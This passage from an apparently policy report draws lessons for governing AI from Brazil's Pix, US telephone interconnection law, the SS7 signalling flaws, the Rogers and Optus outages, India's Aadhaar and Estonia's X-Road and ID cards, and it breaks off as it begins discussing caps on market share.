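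The record partly supports them. Because the central bank controlled access, it was able to have a supplier cut off soon after the theft began, without waiting for a court or another regulator. It also publishes unflattering figures, such as the 9.3 percent recovery rate. But running the system didn't let it see every payment, because payments between two customers of the same institution never reach the settlement system. Institutions have had to report those payments only since November 2025.

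The central bank also has a reason to judge Pix favourably. It says that attackers have never breached its own systems. This is consistent with the known facts of the theft, but it is the operator's claim about itself, in a report that also lists the awards Pix has won. Before the theft, the central bank had allowed unauthorised payment companies into the system, and each new entrant helped it meet its goals for competition and access. It is conjecture that these goals made it less cautious, but an outside supervisor would not have had the same incentive to admit the companies.

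In Brazil, separate departments of the central bank regulate Pix and run its settlement system, but they answer to the same leadership. India keeps the operator of its payment system and the regulator in separate organisations, although the operator's owners include banks that it serves. The Federal Reserve has limited legal authority over private payment systems and has instead gained much of its influence by running its own services. A public AI developer might give similar influence to a government with few powers over AI companies, but the Federal Reserve built its position over a century in which most banks needed its accounts, and no AI company needs anything comparable from a public developer.

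### How far the payment record applies to AI

Checks on the form of a payment did not stop the C&M theft, in which every order was correctly formed, and they do not stop scams in which the victim authorises the payment. In both cases, the deception takes place outside the message. AI agents can be deceived in the same way, and messages to them should be harder to check than payments. Spending limits on unfamiliar devices work without anyone judging the sender's intentions. A company could limit an agent's purchases in the same way, but no equivalent limit applies to advice on how to build a weapon.

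Payments are easier to reverse than most harm from AI, but even money has been hard to get back in Brazil. BMP had recovered at least 30 percent of its loss within days because it noticed within hours. Typical scam victims recover less than a tenth of their losses. In both cases, recovery depended on freezing the money before it moved on, which would not work for hospital records that an AI agent had already disclosed.

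BMP learned of the theft quickly because another institution asked about a large transfer, and BMP could then see which other payments it had not authorised. A subtle flaw in a model may not prompt a similar inquiry. Any system that connects AI agents from different companies would need another way to find faults, such as regularly comparing records of each agent's actions with what its user asked for.

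The gains from interoperability depend on whether users need to reach one another. India's increase of more than 50 percent came from joining two groups of people who wanted to exchange money. Agents that place orders for their users have a similar need, but someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a document does not. Copestake and colleagues note that other research finds interoperability can weaken companies' incentives to invest in their networks, and that India avoided this problem because public bodies provided the infrastructure. Private companies pay for most AI infrastructure, so an interoperability mandate could reduce their spending. The effect on safety would depend on whether they cut back on faster models or on security.

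## Evidence from telephone interconnection rules

Telephone companies, like AI companies, own expensive infrastructure that their rivals would like to use, so they are a closer comparison than India's payment apps, which ran on infrastructure that public bodies provided. American telephone law also separates a duty to connect with rivals from a duty to lease them parts of a network, and these duties seem to have had different effects.

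### Why a dominant network refuses to connect

Suppose a town has 100 telephone users, 90 on network A and 10 on network B. If the networks connect, everyone can call 99 other people. If A refuses to connect, its customers can still call 89 people, but B's can call only 9, so B's customers have a strong reason to switch to A. Once they have switched, A can raise its prices. If each network had 50 customers, a refusal would leave everyone able to call only 49 people, and neither network could expect to gain. Networks of similar size therefore often connect voluntarily, while a small network usually needs a law to get a connection to a large one.

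American Bell behaved much like network A after its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent telephone companies opened, and Bell generally refused to connect them to its long-distance lines. It agreed to connect them in December 1913, under threat of an antitrust case. A dominant network can also achieve the same effect as refusing by charging a high price for each call it accepts or by handling rivals' calls badly, so an interconnection rule has to cover price and quality as well. An AI company with a leading assistant would have the same options if smaller companies' agents needed to deal with it.

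### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

By the 1990s Americans could choose among long-distance companies, but in most areas one company still owned nearly all the local lines. The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 tried to open local service to competition. Its duties, in the U.S. Code's *Interconnection* (2011), grow heavier with a company's power:

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Every telecommunications carrier | Connect its network, directly or indirectly, with other carriers' networks |
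| Every local telephone company | Let customers keep their numbers when they switch, allow resale of its services, and arrange payment for completing rivals' calls |
| Incumbents, which already ran an area's local service in 1996 | Connect at any technically feasible point and at the quality they give themselves, lease parts of their networks separately, sell services at wholesale prices, and give notice of technical changes that affect rivals |

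Rural incumbents were exempt from the heaviest duties until a rival made a request that the state regulator judged feasible and not unduly burdensome. Companies with fewer than 2 percent of the nation's lines could ask for relief. A rival first negotiated with the incumbent. If the talks failed, either side had from 135 to 160 days after the rival's request to negotiate to ask the state regulator to arbitrate.

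The duty to lease went much further than the duty to connect, because it let a new company rent the wire into a customer's house, known as the local loop, and sell telephone service over it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide which parts of their networks incumbents must lease, and to consider whether a rival would struggle to offer its service without a given part.

The FCC also chose the method for setting prices, which state regulators then applied. The method based the price on what a part of the network would cost an efficient company using current technology, regardless of what the incumbent had spent. Suppose a line cost $1,200 to build but would cost $800 today. If financing and wear cost 12 percent of the construction cost each year and upkeep costs $4 a month, the monthly price is $16 using the historical cost and $12 using the current cost. The FCC wanted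 to avoid rewarding past waste. Incumbents complained that they could not recover money they had already spent, but the Supreme Court upheld the method in 2002.

Economists including Jerry Hausman and Robert Pindyck made the more serious objection that prices based on cost ignore the risk of failure. Suppose a company can spend 100 on a new network that has an even chance of earning 250 or nothing. The expected revenue is 125, so the company builds. If the law lets rivals lease a successful network at cost, the company earns only 100 when it succeeds, so the expected revenue falls to 50 and the company doesn't build. The lease price would have to be 200, twice the cost, for the company to break even.

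An AI company that trains a new model takes a similar risk, so requiring it to lease its models or computing power at cost would probably discourage investment. Critics of the telephone rules object to this effect, but it could be an advantage in AI if the company cut its spending on capability and not on security.

### Entry, prices and investment

By the FCC's count, new companies increased their share of American local lines from about 4 percent at the end of 1999 to about 18 percent at the end of 2004. Many of them leased a complete set of network parts from the incumbent and added little equipment of their own. In March 2004 a federal appeals court rejected the rules behind this arrangement, and the FCC ended it the following year. AT&T, by then mainly a long-distance company and one of the largest users of leased lines, had already stopped seeking new household customers. The incumbent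 SBC bought AT&T in 2005, and Verizon, another incumbent, bought AT&T's rival MCI soon afterwards. The lasting competition came from cable and mobile companies. Governments kept several mobile companies in the market partly by limiting how much radio spectrum each could hold.

Line leasing let more companies sell phone service but added little redundancy, because a cut line disconnected customers whichever company they used. Similarly, a business that uses one AI company's model through another company's product loses service if the model goes down.

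The evidence on prices is fairly favourable to the rules. Economides, Seim and Viard (2008), in *Quantifying the Benefits of Entry into Local Phone Service*, estimated what households in New York State gained from the new companies between 1999 and 2003. Most of the gain came from new kinds of calling plans and differences between companies, and less from lower prices.

American studies reached different conclusions about how lease prices affect investment. *Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment?* (Crandall, Ingraham and Singer, 2004) compared states and found that new companies relied more on their own lines, relative to leased ones, where leasing cost more. A 2002 study by Willig and colleagues, which AT&T submitted to the FCC, found that incumbents invested more in states with lower lease prices. The findings could both be right, because one is about new companies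 and the other is about incumbents. Neither is conclusive, because regulators set lower prices where networks are cheap to build, and companies may build more in those places anyway.

European evidence is stronger because it covers more operators or compares much smaller areas. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, followed more than 70 operators in 20 countries over ten years. Their method allows for investment influencing regulation as well as the reverse. Stricter access rules reduced investment by individual companies and across the industry. Grajek and Röller also found that regulators granted more access where incumbents had invested more, which gives incumbents another reason to invest less.

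European regulators had hoped that new companies would lease lines at first and build their own networks later, a theory known as the ladder of investment. Bacache, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014) tested this theory in *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures*, using data from 15 countries between 2002 and 2010. They found no evidence that companies leasing local lines went on to build new lines to customers.

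The best evidence for access rules comes from *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015). The study uses detailed local data from across the United Kingdom, where companies could lease the incumbent's lines and install their own broadband equipment at the exchange. These new companies increased the number of households with broadband only in the early years, but they continued to improve the quality of service. Competition from cable, which had its own network and no duty to share it, improved both quality and take-up.

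The findings are compatible, since leasing can improve the service sold over an old network while weakening the incentive to build a new one. They concern only the duty to lease. The duty to connect requires companies to exchange calls but leaves each in control of its own network. Requiring an AI assistant to accept requests from rivals' agents would be closer to the duty to connect, while requiring a company to rent out its models at a regulated price would be closer to the duty to lease.

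### How connection fees created profitable abuse

The 1996 Act required local phone companies to arrange payment for completing calls from each other's customers. Ordinary calls go in both directions, so the payments roughly cancel out, and the arrangement seemed fair. But new companies soon found customers that received calls and almost never made them. The most profitable were dial-up internet providers, whose users stayed on the line for hours.

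A dial-up user who was online for two hours a day used about 3,600 minutes a month. At a fee of 0.5 cents a minute, the user's telephone company owed $18 for those calls, which could be more than the user paid for the whole telephone line. In 2001 the FCC began lowering the fee for these calls in steps to 0.07 cents a minute, which would reduce the $18 to about $2.50.

The abuse then moved to rural telephone companies, some of which could charge long-distance companies high fees for completing calls because rural networks are expensive. A few of them shared the money with free conference-call and chat services that brought in very large numbers of calls. Some long-distance companies also tried to save on the fees by handing rural calls to cheap intermediaries, and many of those calls never connected. These badly set fees had made the links between networks less reliable. In 2011 the FCC began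 phasing out most fees for completing calls, leaving each company to recover its costs from its own customers.

A fee encourages abuse when it exceeds the cost of the work and one side can generate traffic at will. AI agents can generate requests far more cheaply than people can make calls, so a fee for each request answered would be easier to exploit. But without a fee, unwanted requests would cost the sender almost nothing, and cheap calls have already led to a great deal of telephone spam.

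### A signalling system that assumed trust

Telephone networks exchange signalling messages to set up calls, find customers' phones and deliver texts. Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), a set of protocols for these messages, dates from the 1970s. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, explains in *SS7* that the system's designers expected state-owned networks, tightly controlled access and operators who trusted one another. SS7 does not check who sent a message or encrypt it.

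This was reasonable while only a few national companies could send messages. Competition and international roaming then brought in many more companies, some of which resold their access. Outsiders who obtained access could track phones and intercept or reroute calls and texts. Each new member could put every other member's customers at risk, much as a weak participant can in Pix. SS7 had no limit comparable to the one in Pix, where thieves could take only the money in certain accounts.

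A working group set up in June 2016 under a joint council of the FCC and industry examined the problem. It warned carriers to respond cautiously, because the overwhelming majority of signalling traffic was legitimate and a poorly designed filter would block real customers. The council recommended measures including filtering and authenticating traffic between networks, and in August 2017 the FCC publicly encouraged companies to adopt its advice.

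It is hard to tell how well this voluntary approach worked. According to EFF, a digital rights group, when the FCC later asked whether it needed to audit carriers' defences, Verizon, T-Mobile, AT&T and their trade association replied that their defences worked and no audit was necessary. But Kevin Briggs, a telecommunications expert at the federal cybersecurity agency, said he believed that unauthorised attempts to get users' data had succeeded. EPIC, a privacy group, cites Senator Ron Wyden's complaint that the government had never set minimum cybersecurity requirements for wireless carriers. Without an audit, the FCC had little basis for choosing between the companies' account and Briggs's.

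The British regulator Ofcom took a firmer approach in April 2025 and banned operators from leasing out the special network addresses that give access to the signalling system. The ban addresses the risk that a legitimate member will sell its access to someone dishonest, which authentication alone can't prevent. Since 2021, American law has required many telephone companies to digitally sign calls to show who vouches for the caller's number. The signature helps investigators trace a call, but it can't show that the caller is honest.

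SS7 is still widely used, partly because no operator can replace it alone without losing contact with the others. Designers of links between AI agents could avoid the same problem by requiring authentication, and a way to expel members, before many companies depend on the links.

### The Rogers outage in Canada

Early on July 8, 2022, staff at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone companies, deleted a filter while cleaning up network equipment settings. Routing information flooded the central routers, which had no overload protection and began to crash within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, home telephone or internet service, and Rogers did not fully restore it until the next morning. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, the CRTC, attributes the outage to a configuration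 error and weak checks, and finds no flaw in the network's basic design.

The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the project high risk, but its software lowered the rating after each success. By the sixth phase the change was rated "low" risk and needed no laboratory test. An AI developer that relaxes its checks after several uneventful releases makes the same mistake if the next release differs from the earlier ones.

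Rogers's mobile and fixed-line services depended on the same central routers, and so did the tools it used to repair the network. Employees relied on Rogers phones and couldn't reach one another, so the company had to send them competitors' SIM cards. Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause of the outage. Independent internet providers that used Rogers lines also lost service, as did Interac, a national payment network.

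Other mobile networks were working normally, but most Rogers customers couldn't use them even for emergency calls. A phone looks for another network when it loses its own signal, but Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't complete their calls. Some newer phones could switch automatically for a 9-1-1 call, and some other calls got through on Rogers' older 2G and 3G equipment. Customers could also have removed their SIM cards to reach another network, but Rogers didn't tell them this during the outage.

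### Duties to help after the outage

Canada's industry minister gave telecom companies 60 days to agree on emergency roaming and mutual assistance, according to the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne on Canada's telecommunications reliability agenda* (2022). The agreement took effect on September 9, 2022. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding on Telecommunications Reliability*, published by the industry ministry (ISED), a company in serious network trouble can phone another and ask it to carry calls, texts and data. The helper gives priority to 9-1-1 calls, and both companies report to the authorities within 30 days.

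The duty only requires a helper to make reasonable efforts. The helper can refuse if it expects its own service to suffer, and it doesn't have to add capacity. These limits are understandable, because a network that took on too many extra customers could fail too. But Rogers had over 10 million mobile customers in 2022, and its competitors probably couldn't have carried all of those customers' normal traffic. The agreement also doesn't solve the problem of phones that stay attached to a partly working network. Xona Partners recommended that Rogers test emergency roaming in that situation.

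The agreement has still proved useful. CRTC's *Emergency Roaming and Mutual Assistance Reports*, a public list of filings, includes an April 2026 letter from Telus, another large company, which had asked Rogers for emergency roaming where their coverage overlapped. Rogers also told the Competition Tribunal that it would spend $286 million to separate its mobile and fixed-line networks. Separation reduces the two networks' shared dependence, while the mutual assistance agreement helps only if another company has spare capacity.

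### The emergency-call failure at Optus

Australia's second-largest telephone company, Optus, had a smaller but deadlier failure on September 18, 2025. Its contractor, Nokia, was upgrading 18 firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between parts of a network. After 15 successful upgrades, engineers took the sixteenth firewall out of service without redirecting its traffic. Ordinary calls found another route automatically, but calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not.

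The Optus triple zero outage lasted about 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Of 605 emergency calls, 455 failed to connect, according to AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that Optus eventually linked the outage to two deaths and that coroners are still investigating.

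Australian phones are supposed to try any available network when their own can't carry an emergency call, but most of those made during the Optus outage still failed. An independent review by Kerry Schott found that many phones could take 40 to 60 seconds to switch, during which the caller heard only silence. Few people in an emergency would wait that long, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*.

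Two precautions contributed to the failure. The engineers took firewalls out of service to be careful, which they had not done in six earlier upgrades of this kind. Optus had also shortened a timer on emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10, because one model of Google phone had trouble retrying after a failed call. Other Australian networks used between 150 and 600 seconds, and Optus has since returned to 600. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, criticises the review for attributing the outage to carelessness. The engineers followed the approved procedure, which three reviewers had checked, and the review doesn't explain why anyone chose it. If that procedure was at fault, disciplining staff won't prevent a repeat.

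Optus and Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem. Both companies received automatic alerts, but staff assumed the upgrade had caused them. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which made a regional failure hard to see. Its call centre also did not pass on complaints from five customers.

The formula for two systems failing together assumes that the backup takes over whenever the first system fails. When the Rogers and Optus networks failed, healthy rival networks were within reach, but callers were not moved to them automatically, or were moved too slowly, because the failing networks were still partly working. An AI model that still answers, but answers badly, could keep an automatic backup from taking over in the same way.

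Optus had another outage on September 11, 2026, which lasted 76 minutes (The Straits Times, *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia*, 2026) and blocked 46 emergency calls (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026). Later that month, a Senate committee recommended that the government consider having a public body run the central emergency-call service, which the private company Telstra now runs. The committee also wanted companies to carry one another's customers whenever a network is unavailable. Labor senators doubted that this compulsory roaming was the best remedy, and Coalition senators wanted to wait for the competition regulator's inquiry. A public operator would not have prevented the 2025 failure, which happened inside Optus before the calls reached Telstra. Compulsory roaming would have helped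 only if phones had switched quickly.

### Compulsory outage reports

American outage reporting grew out of a failure in January 1990, when AT&T's long-distance network lost roughly half its calls for nine hours. All 114 of its main switches ran the same faulty software, and each switch that restarted sent messages that could crash its neighbours. After more failures in 1991, the FCC required phone companies to report large outages and set up a council with the industry to study them. A successor to that council later examined SS7.

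The reports allowed outsiders to compare the causes of outages across companies. Richard Kuhn, a government computer scientist, analysed two years of them in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997). Human error caused about half of the outages. Overloads caused only 6 percent of outages but 44 percent of the customer time lost. A single company's records would have included too few overloads to show this.

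Canada had no general duty to report outages when Rogers's network failed. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks and more than six to notify the CRTC. The operator of the public alert system learned of the outage from the news and called Rogers. The CRTC introduced temporary reporting rules in March 2023 and permanent ones in November 2025. The CRTC's *Mandatory notification and reporting of major telecommunications service outages* (2025) explains that the mutual assistance agreement was not enough because companies had to notify the government only when they asked one another for help.

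The Canadian rules measure an outage in user-minutes, the number of users affected multiplied by its length in minutes:

10,000 users × 60 minutes = 600,000 user-minutes

The CRTC defines a major outage as one that reaches 600,000 user-minutes and lasts at least 30 minutes. Companies must notify the authorities within two hours and explain the cause within 30 days. The American threshold is 900,000 user-minutes. The Rogers outage, which affected 12 million customers, would have reached the Canadian threshold in about three seconds, though it would still have had to last 30 minutes to count as major. The CRTC treats emergency services separately because emergency calls can fail while almost every customer's phone appears to work, as happened at Optus.

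The main Canadian outage measure covers only a complete loss of service. The CRTC left out poor service because it is hard to define and depends partly on each user's experience. An AI reporting rule modelled on telephone outage rules would therefore cover crashes that customers notice anyway but miss many less obvious faults, such as a model giving slightly wrong advice.

Reports also depend on what a company knows. At 2:45 p.m. on the day of the 2025 outage, about 14 hours after the upgrade began, Optus emailed the government that some customers were having trouble with emergency calls (Optus, 2025). A government report six days later still gave the outage's duration as between 10 and 14 hours, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187*.

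Australia has since given regulators more power to look inside phone companies. A review of the 2023 Optus outage led to the creation of a "Triple Zero custodian" to oversee the whole emergency-call service. At the custodian's request, the communications regulator, ACMA, ordered Optus to hand over its procedures for outages and for testing before system changes (ACMA, *Action on telco consumer protections*, 2026). ACMA also sued Optus in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches of its emergency-call duties (ACMA, 2026). The order can reveal a weak procedure before it causes harm, whereas the lawsuit came ten months after the outage it concerned.

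### How far the telephone record applies to AI

Signalling messages come in fixed types, so an operator can block a type that a given partner has no reason to send. Even so, operators have spent years trying to filter out harmful messages without blocking legitimate ones. A request from an AI agent can contain almost anything, so rules about who may connect and what each party may do are likely to protect agents better than checks on the wording of requests.

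Rogers promised to refund customers for a day without service, but a refund can't undo a missed emergency call, and a company can't take back a phone's location once a stalker has it. Telephone companies can still prevent further harm by disconnecting a dangerous partner. A company could also disconnect an agent that runs on its own computers, but no one can disconnect every copy of an open-weight model.

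Callers notice at once when a call fails, but it took 13 hours for that information to reach anyone at Optus who could fix the fault. If a fault as plain as a dead emergency line can go unrecognised that long, companies are unlikely to find subtle errors in an AI model by waiting for complaints. They would do better to regularly test each model on questions with known answers, and to examine the results separately for each region or type of user, since the failure at Optus didn't show up in the national average.

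## Evidence from public identity and data-exchange systems

Payment systems such as Pix and UPI work only because banks already know who their customers are. Some governments provide a shared service for identifying people, and some also run a common system through which agencies and companies request records from one another. Policymakers call these services and public payment systems *digital public infrastructure*, meaning shared public systems that others build services on. India holds the identity data of more than a billion people in one database. Estonia leaves each record with the agency that collected it and standardises requests between agencies.

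### How Aadhaar and X-Road handle a request

India's identity system, Aadhaar, gives each resident a 12-digit number. The Unique Identification Authority of India stores the number with the person's fingerprints, iris scans, photograph and basic details. A resident buying subsidised rice at a ration shop gives their number and presses a finger on the shop's reader, which encrypts the print and sends it through licensed intermediaries to the central database. The database compares it with the print stored under that number and returns a yes or a no. The Authority logs which organisation asked and when, but not why, and that organisation keeps its own log.

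Estonia's X-Road, which has run since 2001, identifies organisations and leaves them to identify people. Suppose a city council needs a resident's address from the population register. The council's *Security Server*, a gateway between its system and X-Road, looks up the register's location in a list of members. It then signs the request with the council's key and sends it, encrypted, straight to the register's gateway. That gateway checks the signature and whether the register has granted the council access, then returns the signed record. Both sides log the exchange. According to X-Road's description of its security, the central server holds only the list of members and the common rules, so the resident's address never passes through it.

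Every Aadhaar check needs the central database, whereas X-Road gateways keep a copy of the list and can work while the central server is down. The gateways still all depend on a service that time-stamps their logs. If time-stamping fails, a gateway by default keeps processing messages for only four hours, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road* by NIIS, the Nordic institute that develops the software. NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* explains that a gateway can log whole messages, only their headers, or nothing, and that only the full logs can serve as evidence afterwards.

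The operator of X-Road sees much less than the operator of a central database, but it can still see which systems depend on which. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission service, notes that the operator can monitor every member's traffic. Estonia also publishes request counts, so outsiders can study these dependencies without seeing anyone's records. According to Envisioning's *X-Road national data exchange layer*, X-Road carried 374.9 million queries among 1,000 organisations in July 2026.

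X-Road's central components have been reliable. The National Audit Office's *Administration and reliability of X-Road*, which uses figures from December 2020, counted one significant interruption from a central fault in three years. The auditors were more concerned about the members. Of the 725 organisations connected at the time, 525 were private, and none of the state agencies in the audit checked a company's security before giving it data. The members used 164 gateways, an average of more than four members per gateway. C&M Software created a similar exposure in Brazil's payment system. An attacker who took over a shared X-Road gateway could reach only the services that data owners had opened to its users, which limits the damage.

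Aadhaar's central database is exposed through the many offices that can look up its records. In January 2018 a reporter for *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, paid 500 rupees (about $8) for a login that showed the name and address behind any Aadhaar number. The Authority said the fingerprints and iris scans were safe.

### Fingerprint checks on food rations in Jharkhand

India's largest welfare programme sells subsidised grain through licensed shops, and some of the grain never reaches the households it is meant for, a loss economists call *leakage*. Fingerprint checks should stop dealers from recording sales to people who don't exist, but they can't stop dealers from giving real customers less grain than the records show.

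Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the introduction of Aadhaar checks in Jharkhand. The experiment covered about 15 million people, and randomly chosen areas got the checks first. On their own, the checks did not reduce leakage. Households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 percent less.

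Leakage fell only when the state began using the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop, subtracting the stock that the records implied the dealer still had. Some dealers no longer had that grain, so their customers went short too. Over the whole reform, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point. The evidence on the later changes is weaker than the evidence on the checks because the state did not randomise the later changes. Muralidharan and colleagues blame the harm mainly on how officials managed the transition.

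The state also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to invented people. The Wire reports that, in the economists' sample survey, close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, or about seven for every false card. Even a fairly accurate rule can cancel mostly genuine cards when false cards are rare. If 1 card in 100 is false, and a rule catches every false card but also 7 percent of the genuine ones, about 87 percent of the cards it cancels are genuine. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that blocks users it suspects of misuse.

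A gentler introduction worked better in Andhra Pradesh, which Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar have also compared with Jharkhand. Biometric smartcards for work payments and pensions made payments faster and reduced theft there without reducing access. Officials kept paying people who did not yet have a card.

### The flaw in Estonia's identity cards

An Estonian identity card uses a secret key stored on a chip to prove who its holder is. Anyone can read the matching public key, which the chip makes by multiplying two very large prime numbers. The card is safe as long as nobody can work out the primes from their product. To save time, chips from the German company Infineon generated primes that followed a pattern, which made the search for them far shorter.

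Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, found the pattern by statistically analysing many keys, without taking a chip apart. The chips had carried official security certificates since at least 2012. Breaking one key of a common length would have taken about 140 years on a single processor core, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing power spread over many machines. At the lower price, breaking the 760,000 cards that Estonia later suspended would have cost about $15 billion, so the practical danger was an attack on a few valuable targets. AI models usually lack this protection, because a prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards can cost almost nothing to reuse on the others.

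The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. Replacing them would have taken at least a year, according to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by an Estonian technology company. But the chip could also run a second kind of cryptography that did not have the flaw, so engineers wrote an update that switched the cards over to it. Estonia's Information System Authority, RIA, had already begun updating cards over the internet in March 2016. Of the first 471,000 cards repaired, holders updated 339,000 remotely and took the other 132,000 to police service points, as RIA's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018) records. The dates in RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) and Nemec and colleagues' timeline show where the time went:

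| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the warning to Infineon until the researchers told RIA | 7 months |
| From RIA's learning of the flaw until the repair software was ready | 8 weeks |
| From the software's release until police suspended 760,000 cards | 9 days |
| From the suspension until holders had repaired 43 percent of those cards | 5 weeks |

By the end of March 2018, holders had repaired 494,000 cards, 95 percent of those in electronic use. The state then cancelled nearly 300,000 others. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports no known case of misuse. This is a good result for a single issuer, which could suspend every card with one decision and repair them all with one piece of software.

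The single issuer was also the reason one fault reached more than half the population. Nearly 5,000 public and private services relied on the card. The main alternative, a mobile-phone identity that already used the safer cryptography, had 160,000 users, compared with 520,000 cards in electronic use the year before. It was a good backup because it differed from the card, but most people didn't have it.

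Splitting the cards among ten issuers would not necessarily have helped. If each issuer had the same chance of a fault, the expected number of faulty cards would be unchanged, though the cards would rarely all fail at once. If all ten had bought Infineon's chip, all the cards would have failed together and each issuer would have needed its own repair. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the number of affected chips worldwide at a billion or more, in the identity documents of at least ten other countries and in computers from several makers. Other countries had no comparable way to update cards remotely, and they cancelled the affected certificates.

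Estonia lost more time waiting to be warned of the flaw in its ID cards than repairing it. Infineon knew of the flaw in February 2017. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that Austria cancelled its affected certificates in June and told Estonia, but that RIA decided the warning did not concern Estonian cards. Gemalto, the cards' manufacturer, says it told Estonia in June, and the agencies reply that the information was too vague. Researchers warned Estonia in August, but it kept issuing flawed cards until 25 October. RIA concluded that international notification systems suit incidents that have already done harm but work badly for weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. An AI reporting rule limited to harm already done would likewise miss a dangerous flaw that a developer had found in testing.

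### Researchers, access logs and supervisors

Outside researchers found other faults in the cards. Arnis Parsovs of the University of Tartu found 15 cards with badly damaged public keys and used one card's key to forge a signature. RIA did not pass the details to the electoral committee, which had to decide that September whether to allow online voting. ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards* describes how later work with a Tartu researcher exposed nearly 12,500 cards whose keys the manufacturer had generated outside the chip, against the rules. Outsiders could find these faults because they could test the keys against published cryptographic standards. Testing an AI model takes more resources, but outsiders need access to models too, because official checks can miss flaws, as when Infineon's went undetected for years despite certification.

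Access logs help only if somebody reads them. Estonia's data tracker shows people which agencies have looked at their data. RIA's *Data tracker* explains that RIA supplies the common specification but each database owner has to build its own connection, which may be one reason coverage is thin. According to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), the tracker is voluntary and covers 22 databases nine years after its launch. The justice minister says it has exposed several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, and a government bill would extend it to about 300 databases.

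Estonian agencies could request people's bank statements through a register that lacked such checks. The Chancellor of Justice (2026), an independent official who checks that the state respects the constitution, found that agencies made tens of thousands of queries without a clear legal basis between January 2024 and February 2025, and that nobody outside the agencies was checking them. The government issued rules for the register within days of the Chancellor's intervention in July 2025, and later required every agency using it to join the data tracker by 1 October 2026.

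The tax authority and the bailiffs met that deadline. The police and the Internal Security Service did not, so the justice ministry cut off their access, as Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026) reports. The security service wants its access back and argues that the law does not require the tracker for security work, according to Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026). A public body that controls a shared system can enforce conditions even on the police. But the ministry responsible for the register let it run without proper rules until an outsider objected, which supports separating the operator from the supervisor.

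The Chancellor's staff have also inspected an AI system. In 2024 they visited offices of the Unemployment Insurance Fund, where a model predicts how likely a jobseeker is to find work. They found no unlawful use of data and recommended that the fund explain the model better to the public. A counsellor makes every decision at the fund and the model does one narrow task, so the visit is weak evidence of how well the Chancellor's office could inspect a general-purpose model.

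### Extending the model to AI

Some supporters of public AI want governments to treat it as another layer of digital public infrastructure. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that publishing a model's parameters does little for people who lack the computers and staff to run it. They want public bodies to pay for running, improving and maintaining open models as well as training them. They also argue that open models are often less safe than closed ones because testing and monitoring need steady funding, which volunteers can't provide but public hosting could.

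Cost is the most serious objection, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge much of it. X-Road's software is free to copy and its central server holds little more than a list, but every answer from a model uses computing power. They compare AI to a lighthouse that shipowners pay for through dues, and say that who collects the dues will determine how democratic access is. They report that Europe's separate projects for national languages spread public computing so thinly that none could build a frontier model. A single shared model would avoid that problem, but a flaw in it would reach every service built on it, as the Infineon flaw did. A common way to identify AI agents and log their requests would be much cheaper than a shared model and much closer to what India and Estonia have built.

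Public AI infrastructure could check who sent a request more easily than whether the request was harmful. An identity check gives a yes-or-no answer, and X-Road can reject an organisation that lacks permission, but neither can tell whether an official has a good reason to look at a bank statement. An AI agent with a valid identity would pose the same problem, as a digitally signed telephone call does.

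Estonia could repair its identity cards by replacing their keys, but nobody can replace Meena's fingerprints if they leak, or give a family back the meals it missed. A company that hosts its own AI model can correct it for all users at once, while Estonia had to wait for cardholders to install an update. The developer of an open-weight model is worse off than Estonia was, because it can't recall copies of the model.

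The flawed cards worked normally for three years, so complaints from cardholders would not have revealed the problem. Families in Jharkhand knew at once that they had lost their rations, but the state saved the same amount whether a cancelled card belonged to a real person or an invented one. Surveyors had to find the households to learn which cards were real. Similarly, an AI company that counts only the requests it blocks would need to check a sample of them to learn how many came from honest users.

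## Evidence from caps on market share

A concentration cap limits a company's size, whereas interoperability rules and shared public systems let it grow as large as its customers make it. To enforce a cap, a regulator has to decide what to count and what to do when a company exceeds the limit. India has spent six years trying to enforce such a cap on payment apps. The United States has tried limits on bank deposits and radio spectrum, with different results.

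### What a cap can limit

The choice of what to count largely decides how a regulator can enforce the cap:

| What the cap limits | Example | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or usage | One app's share of India's UPI payments | The app refuses new customers |
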